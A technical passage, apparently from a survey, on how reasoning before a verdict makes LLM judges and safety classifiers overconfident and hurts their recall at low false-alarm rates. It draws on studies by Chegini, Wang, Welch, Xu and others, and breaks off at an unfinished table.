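When a model reasons first, the probability of its verdict depends on the reasoning trace, which has usually already reached a conclusion. Suppose the trace on the ginger tea listing ends, "So this is a medical claim, and the policy bans it." Any verdict other than "violates" would contradict that sentence, so the model gives "violates" a probability close to 1, and would do so even if the conclusion were wrong. The probability therefore mainly measures whether the verdict agrees with the trace. It matches the verdict's chance of being correct only if the traces reach correct conclusions that often.

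In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) measured how probable a fact-checking judge's verdict was after it had reasoned. Fact-checking resembles compliance judging because the judge applies written definitions of its verdicts. The judge reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. Xu had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fill in a form that put the reasoning field before the verdict field. Across 279 responses, the median probability of the verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of those responses, the judge decided that the evidence supported or refuted a claim labeled as conflicting in the dataset. The word "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely tokens in any of the 57.

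These near-certain verdicts changed in 62 of the 279 cases when Xu ran the same model with the same prompts through a different provider's servers.

A wrong answer can also get a high probability just because it already appears in the trace. *TrAC* (2026) gives an example in which the trace correctly reaches $x - 2 = 8$, but the model then answers 8 instead of 10. The 8 may still get a high probability because the model has just written it.

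### The doubt that one reading misses

The variance of the verdict shows how much uncertainty a single reading can miss. Let $V$ be 1 if the verdict is "violates" and 0 if it is "complies". Let $T$ be the reasoning trace and $p(T)$ the probability of "violates" after that trace. The overall probability of "violates" is the average over traces, $m = \mathbb{E}[p(T)]$.

Since $V$ is always 0 or 1, its variance is $m(1-m)$. This is zero when the verdict is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the two verdicts are equally likely. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[p(T)^2]$ splits it into two parts:

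$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Var}(V) &= m - m^2 \\
&= \bigl(\mathbb{E}[p(T)] - \mathbb{E}[p(T)^2]\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[p(T)^2] - m^2\bigr) \\
&= \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(T)(1-p(T))\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(p(T)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
$$

The within-trace part, $\mathbb{E}[p(T)(1-p(T))]$, is the doubt that remains once the trace is complete. The between-trace part, $\mathrm{Var}(p(T))$, comes from traces reaching different conclusions. A single run gives $p(1-p)$ for one trace and no information about the others.

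Suppose 70% of the traces on the ginger tea listing end with a probability of 0.98 for "violates", and the other 30% end with 0.03. The average probability is $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.03 = 0.695$.

| Part of the variance | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Within traces | $0.7 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.03 \times 0.97$ | 0.022 |
| Between traces | $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (0.98 - 0.03)^2$ | 0.190 |
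| Total | $0.695 \times 0.305$ | 0.212 |

About 89% of the variance lies between traces, so detecting it requires sampling several traces for the same case. Most runs return "violates" at 98% confidence, and the rest return "complies" at 97%. If the listing breaks the rule, the judge is right in 70% of runs but has a mean confidence of 97.7%, so it is overconfident by about 28 points.

*ODAR* (2026) splits uncertainty across reasoning paths in the same way, but applies the split to how improbable the output is rather than to a verdict. It assumes, but does not measure, that differences between paths account for most of the uncertainty in rigorous reasoning tasks. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two terms, but averages over possible settings of the model's parameters instead of over traces. The 89% in the example is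 therefore only an illustration, and the real share will differ between judges and cases.

### Why a direct verdict need not show the average

The direct verdict's probability need not equal 0.695, the average over the traces that the model would write. A direct verdict comes after an empty trace, so its probability is $p(\text{empty})$, the value for one unusual trace. For example, a direct verdict might put only 0.40 on "violates" because the model overlooks that an anecdote in a sales listing can work as a claim, while most traces mention this. The shift from 0.40 to 0.98 would then combine a real improvement in the judgment with a loss of visible doubt.

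The method of reading the probability can also distort it. The probabilities of the possible verdicts are usually rescaled to sum to 1, which hides how much probability went to other words. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies this rescaling to all the tokens that can stand for each verdict. Suppose a judge assigns 0.02 to "yes", 0.01 to "no" and 0.97 to words that would begin an explanation. Rescaling gives "yes" a probability of 0.67, although the probability that the judge would give either verdict next was only 0.03.

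In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied judges that pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, but two other small models nearly always did. Across 924 pairs where a judge did not begin with a verdict, a verdict forced at the start mostly favoured whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the responses changed the forced verdict on 89.7% of those pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its text first. The effect on accuracy was under one point in seven of ten conditions. A study that compares direct with reasoned probabilities should therefore report how often the judge began with a verdict without being forced.

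### Narrower scores, often less accurate

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how reasoning narrows a judge's probability distribution and how this affects accuracy. The study tested GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for evaluation). All four date from 2023–24, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense. For the reasoned verdicts, the prompt asked for a short explanation first.

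The judge models had to identify which of two replies people prefer, so this is evidence about judging the quality of replies, not their compliance. The pairs came from two public benchmarks, RewardBench (2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning) and MT-Bench (1,814 pairs). On MT-Bench, Wang, Zhang and Choi measured accuracy on the 1,132 pairs where the human judges were unanimous.

The judges scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, scored both replies in one prompt, or named the better reply. Wang, Zhang and Choi took either the most likely score or the mean score from each judge's probabilities over the possible scores. The mean uses more of the information in those probabilities. Suppose one reply has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, while another has a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of a 6. The replies tie at 7 on the most likely score, but their means are 7.4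 and 6.9. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

Reasoning reduced the spread of the probabilities in every reported comparison for GPT-4o and Llama. When GPT-4o scored replies separately on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.039 with reasoning and 0.103 without, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (about 0.3 and 0.8 points on the original nine-point scale). When GPT-4o chose the better of two replies, the standard deviation was 0.002 with reasoning and 0.065 without. With only two options, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it directly measures how much doubt is left within a trace.

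In their direct prompts for the small models, Wang, Zhang and Choi supplied the opening of the answer, such as "Rating A:", and took the next token as the score. This could have added some artificial spread, as Villuri and colleagues' findings suggest, but it cannot explain GPT-4o's result, because GPT-4o was not prompted this way.

The uncertainty that reasoning removed was often useful. With the mean score, direct scoring was more accurate than reasoned scoring in 30 of 40 comparisons across the two scoring methods. When judges scored replies separately on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average with the mean score, but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. A judge that returns only its most likely score already discards most of the spread across possible scores, so it loses less accuracy when reasoning narrows that spread.

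Naming the better reply was the exception. The small models needed reasoning for this task, as the RewardBench results show.

| Judge (accuracy, using the mean) | Scores replies separately, reasoned | Scores replies separately, direct | Names the better reply, reasoned | Names the better reply, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
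| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two replies at once is harder for a model, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found a similar divide among newer models. On hard comparisons, Qwen3-30B's judgments became much less consistent without reasoning, while those of a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or became slightly more so. The second result concerns consistency rather than accuracy, but both suggest that weaker judges need reasoning more.

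When GPT-4o named the better reply on MT-Bench, reasoning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.3%, but its probabilities moved further from people's judgments, and its squared error rose from 0.101 to 0.136. The squared error compares GPT-4o's probability with the average human judgment across all 1,814 pairs, so it penalises near-certainty on pairs where people disagreed.

The study used one reasoning prompt for each way of judging and did not try to improve these prompts. Better prompts might make reasoned verdicts more accurate, but they would not remove the cause of the narrowing, because the verdict would still come after the reasoning had reached a conclusion.

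### Removing the answer from the trace

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, edited reasoning traces to test why the probability becomes extreme. Their evidence comes from four open models that answered questions about images, both directly and after reasoning. The four datasets cover pet breeds, general knowledge, mathematics and expert-level problems. They measured confidence as the probability of the whole answer, which for a one-token answer is the verdict-token probability before rescaling.

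They argue that the trace settles on an answer before the model states it, and call this "implicit answer conditioning". If $s(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is the confidence in an answer $\hat{y}$ without reasoning and $s(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$ is the confidence after trace $r$, reasoning adds

$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x).$$

On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence in its eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. If the increase came from better evidence, it should have been larger for right answers. Longer reasoning traces tended to go with lower confidence, so they were not the cause either.

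In the main experiment, Welch, Konuk and Smith replaced every mention of the predicted answer in the trace with a mask and recalculated the probability of that answer. The answer stayed the same, so its accuracy could not change. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. They measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect.

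| Qwen3-VL-8B, how well confidence ranks answers | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On general-knowledge questions, masking the answer in the trace restored nearly all of the ranking lost to reasoning. This is good evidence that stating the answer in the trace causes much of the problem. Masking recovered much less on mathematics questions. Removing numbers may disrupt the working, and a calculation can imply its result even when the result is hidden. A compliance trace could also imply its verdict without stating it. For example, "the seller links the tea to arthritis relief, which the policy bans" implies a violation without using the word "violates".

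Repeating the process made the effect stronger. The model reasoned and answered again on 200 mathematics problems, with its earlier traces and answers still in the conversation. After one extra round, the probability of its answer was close to 1, although its accuracy had not improved.

Across the four models and four datasets, reasoning increased the calibration error of the answer probability in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest changes were in InternVL3-9B, whose error on the mathematics problems rose from 0.047 to 0.200 while its accuracy fell by about a point. The mechanism should carry over to compliance judges, which also predict a verdict from their own text, but the size of the effect may not, because an unclear image adds a kind of uncertainty that a written listing lacks.

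### Right and wrong traces both end in certainty

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found the same certainty without using token probabilities. They cut reasoning traces on competition mathematics at several points, added a sentence telling the model to conclude, and sampled eight continuations from each point. They measured agreement among the eight answers by the entropy, $H = -\sum_a q_a \log q_a$, where $q_a$ is the fraction of the eight that gave answer $a$. Entropy is zero if all eight agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers.

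For both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, the entropy fell along the trace and ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong. The certainty is therefore not just an artifact of reading one token. The model also keeps giving the same answer when it is resampled after most of the trace is written. In a safety classifier, the same process would raise the violation probability of a harmless request if the trace wrongly concluded that the request was a violation.

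A reasoning trace may contain signs of a mistake that a single measurement at its end does not show. Grünefeld and colleagues measured the uncertainty at each token in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics and logic puzzles. Traces that led to wrong answers mostly had higher uncertainty throughout, and it usually fell less steeply. A simple classifier using these patterns distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of up to 0.807.

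### What if the reasoning has settled the question?

An extreme probability is sometimes correct. If the judge has checked a listing carefully and found an obvious breach, 0.99 may be a better estimate than the 0.70 it would give without reasoning. But if reasoning raises the judge's mean confidence from 80% to 98%, the judge's accuracy must also rise by 18 points for it to be no more overconfident than before. Reasoning usually improves accuracy by much less.

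Sometimes the greater certainty comes with better probabilities. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's study, when Llama-3.1-8B chose the better reply on RewardBench, reasoning reduced the spread of its verdicts from 0.318 to 0.215, raised accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered the squared error from 0.214 to 0.187. The model's verdicts without reasoning were spread out partly because it was bad at the task.

The three comparisons in which Welch and colleagues found better calibration after reasoning also support this view, but only in part.

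| Model and dataset | Accuracy, direct → reasoned | Calibration error | How well confidence ranks answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B, pet breeds | 65.2% → 70.4% | 0.301 → 0.161 | 0.498 → 0.200 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, pet breeds | 82.2% → 86.4% | 0.150 → 0.136 | 0.644 → 0.010 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, expert problems | 42.9% → 56.7% | 0.431 → 0.410 | 0.521 → 0.124 |

In all three, accuracy rose and calibration error fell, but confidence became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also did not always improve with accuracy. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 80.8%, but its calibration error rose too, from 0.174 to 0.182. A marketplace that acts on every verdict might accept this because more of its verdicts are right, but one that uses the probability to decide which listings a moderator should see would be worse off.

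Agreement between traces does not prove that the verdict is correct. If every trace makes the same mistake, the between-trace variance is zero but the verdict is still wrong.

A judge can also commit to one side of a question even when its own reading of the evidence leaves the question open. Xu's fact-checking study included the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but added a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The dataset labels the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three judges returned "refutes" with a mean confidence of 0.96.

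Xu tested whether judges miss such conflicts by asking them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained material points on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations from each side, for 29 of the 44 conflicting-evidence claims it had earlier labeled supported or refuted. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly chosen a side, the two models answered yes 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Two other judges failed Xu's checks on whether the question worked for them, so their results are not evidence for or against the explanation.

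The fresh question draws attention to conflict, so the answers to it don't show that the judges considered the conflict when they gave the verdict. In a second test, the judges had to list the supporting and refuting evidence before the verdict. Terra still chose one side on 27 conflicting claims, even though it had listed evidence for the other side on 18 of them. Sonnet 5 chose one side on 33 and had listed evidence for the other side on 23. A judge reasoning about the ginger tea could likewise describe both readings of the anecdote and pick one in the last sentence of its trace, leaving the verdict with a probability near 1.

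## What happens when false alarms must be rare?

Most listings on a marketplace break no rules, so even a fairly accurate judge can raise far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 listings make banned medical claims. A judge that catches 77% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of compliant listings makes 770 correct flags and 14,850 false alarms, so about 95% of its flags are wrong. The marketplace can raise the score needed for a flag, but that helps only if violations score higher than false alarms.

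Judges that reason before the verdict tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1 even when they are wrong, so raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes them miss more violations than judges that answer directly. The most direct evidence comes from Chegini and colleagues, who compared verdicts with and without reasoning under strict limits on false alarms.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

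Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the judge gives to "violates" for case $x$, and suppose the platform flags every case with $s(x) \ge \tau$. The false-alarm rate and the recall at that threshold are

$$\text{FA}(\tau) = \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{compliant}), \qquad \text{Rec}(\tau) = \Pr(s \ge \tau \mid \text{violation}).$$

Recall at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ is the best recall available within the limit:

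$$\text{Rec}@\alpha = \max_{\tau:\ \text{FA}(\tau) \le \alpha} \text{Rec}(\tau).$$

Suppose a reasoning judge scores 1,000 compliant cases and 1,000 violations. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flags 150 compliant cases, nearly all with scores above 0.99. A 1% limit allows ten false alarms, so the threshold must rise until only ten of the 150 remain above it. Most of the violations then fall below it too, because their scores are in the same narrow range. The table compares this judge with a less accurate direct judge whose false alarms mostly score between 0.5 and 0.8. The figures are invented, but the accuracy and recall are close to those of one of Chegini and colleagues' models.

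| Judge | False alarms at 0.5 | Violations caught at 0.5 | Accuracy | Threshold that leaves ten false alarms | Violations caught there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned | 150 | 770 | 81% | 0.999 | 140 |
| Direct | 250 | 790 | 77% | 0.80 | 400 |

The reasoning judge does badly because its false alarms are mixed in with the violations at the highest scores. A threshold of 0.999 is not a problem in itself, since recall at a fixed false-alarm rate depends only on the order of the scores. If nearly all the violations scored above 0.9999 and the false alarms just below, recall would be excellent.

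Tied scores make the problem worse. If 30 compliant cases share the highest possible score, any threshold that flags a violation also flags all 30, and recall at the 1% false-alarm limit is zero.

### How the comparison worked

Chegini and colleagues used two tasks. In safety classification, the judge decided whether a user's prompt or a model's response was unsafe. The cases came in nine sets from public benchmarks. In hallucination detection, the judge read a question, a source text and an answer, and decided whether the source supported the answer. The six datasets for this task included medical and financial questions.

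The safety prompts contained only the question of whether the text was safe, with no written policy. The hallucination prompts included a definition of what makes an answer faithful to its source. Hallucination detection is therefore closer to applying a written rule, even though the subject of safety classification is closer to content moderation.

The study covered three kinds of model, all with openly available weights:

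- Five ordinary models, from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, reasoned only when the prompt asked them to.
- Three reasoning models, QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reason by default. An empty reasoning block at the start of the output switched this off.
- Three fine-tuned models had extra training for the task. One was a Llama-3-8B safety classifier, trained on the GuardReasoner dataset of labelled cases with reasoning traces. The others were Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, built for hallucination detection.

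Chegini and colleagues use the probability of the verdict token as the score. For a direct verdict, they read it immediately after the prompt, and for a reasoned one, after the finished reasoning trace.

### More accurate, but fewer violations caught

Reasoning reduced recall most for the fine-tuned safety classifier. It raised the classifier's average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%, but recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8% when false alarms were limited to 1%, and from 19.8% to 3.7% when they were limited to 0.1%.

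| Task and model (direct → reasoned) | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false alarms | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% | 62.6% → 46.0% |
| Safety, ordinary Llama-3-8B | 80.0% → 77.7% | 31.8% → 29.5% | 57.4% → 55.1% |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5% → 81.8% | 36.1% → 24.1% | 62.5% → 57.8% |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% | 59.1% → 40.2% |
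| Hallucination, Lynx-8B | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% | 59.0% → 60.5% |
| Hallucination, Lynx-70B | 76.4% → 86.5% | 56.0% → 52.7% | 69.1% → 68.5% |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 69.1% |

The study includes 19 comparisons, counting each model once for each task it performed. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of them and lowered average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19.

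Chegini and colleagues conclude that reasoning works better once a platform can tolerate more false alarms. Their results support this for hallucination detection, where reasoned verdicts had higher recall in five of ten comparisons at a 5% false-alarm limit and in eight of ten at 15%. On safety, direct verdicts had higher recall for all nine models at 5%. At 15%, four of the five ordinary models still had higher recall without reasoning, and the fifth had the same recall either way.

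Training accounts for much of the gap between direct and reasoned verdicts in the fine-tuned safety classifier. Before training, the same model had a recall of 31.8% for direct verdicts and 29.5% for reasoned ones. Training on the GuardReasoner data raised the direct figure by about eight points and lowered the reasoned figure by about 16. Training doesn't always lower recall for reasoned verdicts, though. In hallucination detection, the fine-tuned Lynx-8B had higher recall than the ordinary Llama-3-8B both with and without reasoning.

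A judge can be more accurate and still rank cases worse, because accuracy depends on the threshold, which here is 0.5. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the fine-tuned classifier's direct verdicts were 66.6% accurate, compared with 81.4% for its reasoned verdicts. But the direct scores ranked violations above compliant cases more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.950 against 0.921. The reported rates imply that about 31% of these cases were violations. At the threshold that gives 5% false alarms, the direct judge catches 74.9% of violations, so its accuracy would be about $0.31 \times 0.749 + 0.69 \times 0.95$, or 89%, compared with about 83% for the reasoned judge. On this dataset, moving the threshold would have raised the direct judge's accuracy more than reasoning did.

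How strict the limit should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, expresses the expected cost per case as

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of cases that are violations, $\text{Miss}$ is the share of violations missed, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a missed violation relative to a false alarm. Suppose that 1% of listings are violations and the marketplace uses the fine-tuned classifier's direct verdicts. Loosening the limit from 1% to 5% adds $0.99 \times 0.04 = 0.0396$ to the cost and saves $0.01 \times 0.226\lambda$. The looser limit is cheaper if a missed violation costs more than about 18 times as much as a false alarm.

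### How false alarms become certain

Chegini and colleagues tested how a reasoning trace affects the score by stopping the trace after every token, adding the opening of the answer form and reading the probability of "unsafe". When the ordinary Llama-3-8B judged one harmless prompt, that probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned, turning a correct judgment into a confident false alarm.

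The average probability across all the false alarms also rose steadily during the reasoning in both tasks. Some of that rise is due to selection, because a case counts as a false alarm only if its probability ends above 0.5. The averages are good evidence that judges end up nearly certain of their false alarms, but not that reasoning makes false alarms more likely.

Reasoning can greatly reduce a judge's false alarms at the usual threshold and still make it catch fewer violations under a strict limit on false alarms. This can happen if the remaining false alarms have very high scores. In safety classification, reasoning reduced the number of safe examples that Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged from 1,095 to 453, compared with direct verdicts. It cleared 705 of the original false alarms and added 63 new ones.

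The score distributions of the fine-tuned classifier fit this account. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of wrong verdicts. Without reasoning, more scores were between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts had less extreme scores. For QwQ-32B, Chegini and colleagues plotted $\log\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, such as 0.99 and 0.9999. More safe examples had extremely high scores with reasoning than without it, so the false alarms remained mixed with the violations even on this scale.

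### Where reasoning helped

CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 used in the hallucination task, was a clear exception. At a 1% false-alarm rate, QwQ-32B's recall rose from 26.6% with direct verdicts to 70.6% with reasoned ones. The other two reasoning models also gained more than 35 percentage points.

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of false alarms. With reasoning, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at the usual threshold, or 24 in every 1,000. A stricter threshold has to remove only 14 of these to reach a 1% false-alarm rate. For the fine-tuned safety classifier, it would have to remove 143 of 153.

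However, reasoning can lower recall at a strict false-alarm limit even when the judge raises few false alarms overall. Lynx-8B wrongly flagged only 4.2% of the faithful CovidQA answers when it reasoned, but its recall at the 1% false-alarm limit fell from 68.8% without reasoning to 57.4% with it.

Reasoning also helped QwQ-32B on financial questions, where its direct verdicts were only 60.2% accurate on a balanced set. Reasoning raised accuracy to 89.5%, recall at 1% false alarms from 10.2% to 15.8%, and recall at 3% from 15.6% to 41.2%. A judge that can barely do the task without reasoning ranks cases poorly, so reasoning has little useful ranking to damage. Checking a marketplace listing's figures against a supplier's certificate may be more like this task than like safety classification.

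Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt" in their title to "hurts" for the March 2026 conference version. The averages support the stronger wording, but the results on CovidQA and the financial questions are a reason to prefer the original.

### Asking the judge for a number

A platform without access to token probabilities might ask the judge to state its confidence. Chegini and colleagues tested this on the safety task with QwQ-32B. They asked the model for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, so each answer gave both a stated confidence and the probability of the verdict token.

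| QwQ-32B, average recall at 1% false alarms | Direct | Reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence but did not make it better than the token probability. Stated confidence after reasoning had zero recall on four of the nine sets of cases. The two measures ranked cases similarly overall, with average rank correlations of 0.86 for direct verdicts and 0.81 for reasoned ones. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence fails at the strict limit because it comes in coarse steps. If the judge writes "95" for hundreds of cases, no threshold can separate them.

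The results in the table also depend heavily on the prompt. Recall from the token probability after reasoning was 8.1% with the ordinary safety prompt and 16.8% with the prompt that asked for a confidence figure, while direct recall barely changed.

### Two simple remedies

One remedy is to tell the judge to be more cautious. Chegini and colleagues added an instruction to answer "unsafe" only if the judge was at least a given percentage certain, and tried levels from 60% to 99%. When the judges reasoned first, a 90% requirement raised recall on ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction changed direct verdicts less, but they still had higher recall overall. It may have more effect with reasoning because the judge can compare a doubtful case with the stated requirement before reaching a conclusion.

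The other remedy is to average the two probabilities:

$$s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{p_{\text{direct}} + p_{\text{reasoned}}}{2}.$$

The average of the reasoned and direct probabilities is about $0.5 + p_{\text{direct}}/2$ when the reasoned probability is close to 1, and about $p_{\text{direct}}/2$ when it is close to 0. The reasoned verdict therefore sorts cases into an upper and a lower group, and the direct probability ranks the cases within each group. The average keeps most of the accuracy of the reasoned verdicts and recovers some of the finer ranking that reasoning removes.

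On CovidQA, the average raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate to 79.2%, higher than with either direct or reasoned verdicts alone. On safety, the average had slightly higher recall than direct verdicts for three of the five ordinary models and lower recall for the other two. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall was 33.0% with the average and 36.1% with direct verdicts alone. The marketplace would also have to run both a direct and a reasoned verdict on every listing.

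### How far the result extends

All the models that Chegini and colleagues tested date from 2024–25, and today's strongest models may make fewer confident false alarms. Some results also depend on very few cases because the limit is so strict. Judging from the reported rates, the XSTest set had only about 370 safe responses, so a 1% limit allowed three false alarms. The fine-tuned classifier's recall on that set was 78.2% without reasoning and zero with it. A few confident mistakes can cause a drop that large, so the averages over several datasets are more reliable than the result for any one.

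*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found a similar gap. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of violations, while a small classifier that gave direct verdicts caught 44.8%. Both guards were trained on the GuardReasoner data, so this result is not fully independent of the one for the fine-tuned classifier. They also differ in architecture and size, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

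Na ran a cleaner test of overall performance by training one small Llama model with and without reasoning traces. Average F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. Na did not report recall at a strict false-alarm limit for these two versions.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) studied guards that read images as well as text. In the one reasoning guard tested, 99.8% of scores were either 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Tied scores are a likely reason, since no threshold can separate violations from false alarms when both score 1.

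There is less evidence on newer commercial models. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on detecting prompts that try to manipulate an AI system. Every model had a higher F1 without reasoning. But reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and to low effort for GPT, and the threshold was fixed at 0.5.

Better training might reduce the problem. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared a guard that gave an explanation before its verdict with one that gave the verdict immediately. After training on examples, explaining first generally brought no benefit. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then aligned the reasoning with the right answers. A judge trained this way might make few enough false alarms to benefit from reasoning, as QwQ-32B did on CovidQA. But neither this study nor the one on prompt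 attacks measured recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### The same loss in search ranking

Search engines also need to put the right cases at the top of a list. In *Beyond Polarization*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether a passage was relevant to a query, then ranked the passages by the probability the model gave to "true". This tests whether reasoning preserves fine differences between cases, although the task is not about compliance. The team trained seven Qwen models, each with and without reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on three benchmarks. The models trained without traces ranked passages better in 20 of 21 comparisons.

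Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning models for correct verdicts. The models then matched or exceeded the direct models' accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, but their rankings were still worse in all nine, by 0.3 to 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues argue that a written trace loses fine distinctions. Those distinctions matter for rankings, which depend on how far each passage is from the line between yes and no, while a verdict depends only on which side of the line the passage falls.

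In another test, one model wrote its verdict, then its reasoning, then the same verdict again. Ranking passages by the probability of the first verdict scored 72.7 on one benchmark, and ranking by the second scored 68.2. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the reasoning in between. But the second verdict's probability may be high partly because the model is copying the first.

Combining several reasoning traces does not fully solve the problem either. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) found that reasoning made it harder for a model to recognise partial relevance. The reasoning model still performed worse than one that answered directly, even after the results of repeated runs were combined.

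### Low recall is not the same as poor calibration

Chegini and colleagues report accuracy, AUROC and recall, but no calibration error. Their results show that reasoning can worsen a judge's discrimination, meaning its ability to rank violations above compliant cases.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, makes the difference clear. It divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number $T$:

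$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $T = 5$, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.80 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71. These less extreme probabilities may match the judge's accuracy much better, but their order is the same. The same ten false alarms remain at the top, so recall at the 1% limit does not change. *Safety-Flag* found that temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of every model it tested without changing any verdicts.

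Direct verdicts can have the opposite problem, ranking cases well but being poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard, a guard model that gives direct verdicts, was among the best at separating harmful from harmless cases. But its calibration error was high, and it gave many wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

Direct verdicts can therefore do better under a strict limit on false alarms, but this does not show that they are better calibrated. In the image-and-text study, Na reported a calibration error of 4.3% for the direct guard, or 1.5% after temperature scaling, but did not report one for the reasoning guard.

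## Is a judge's stated confidence better after reasoning?

A platform without access to its judge's token probabilities can still ask the judge how confident it is. Stated confidence is usually better calibrated when the model has reasoned at length, but it is still too high on hard questions. Reasoning also doesn't always make stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from question answering, where each question has one accepted answer.

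### Reasoning models and ordinary models

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used the same prompt to instruct every model to work through the question step by step, then assess its confidence by reviewing its thinking, and finally choose one of ten confidence classes. Each class pairs a phrase with a probability range, such as "Better than even" (0.5–0.6) or "Highly likely" (0.8–0.9).

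The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall, where reasoning hardly changes accuracy, so any difference in calibration on them is unlikely to come from better answers. The other four sets contain mathematical and non-mathematical questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The table compares Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on it.

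| Questions and model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
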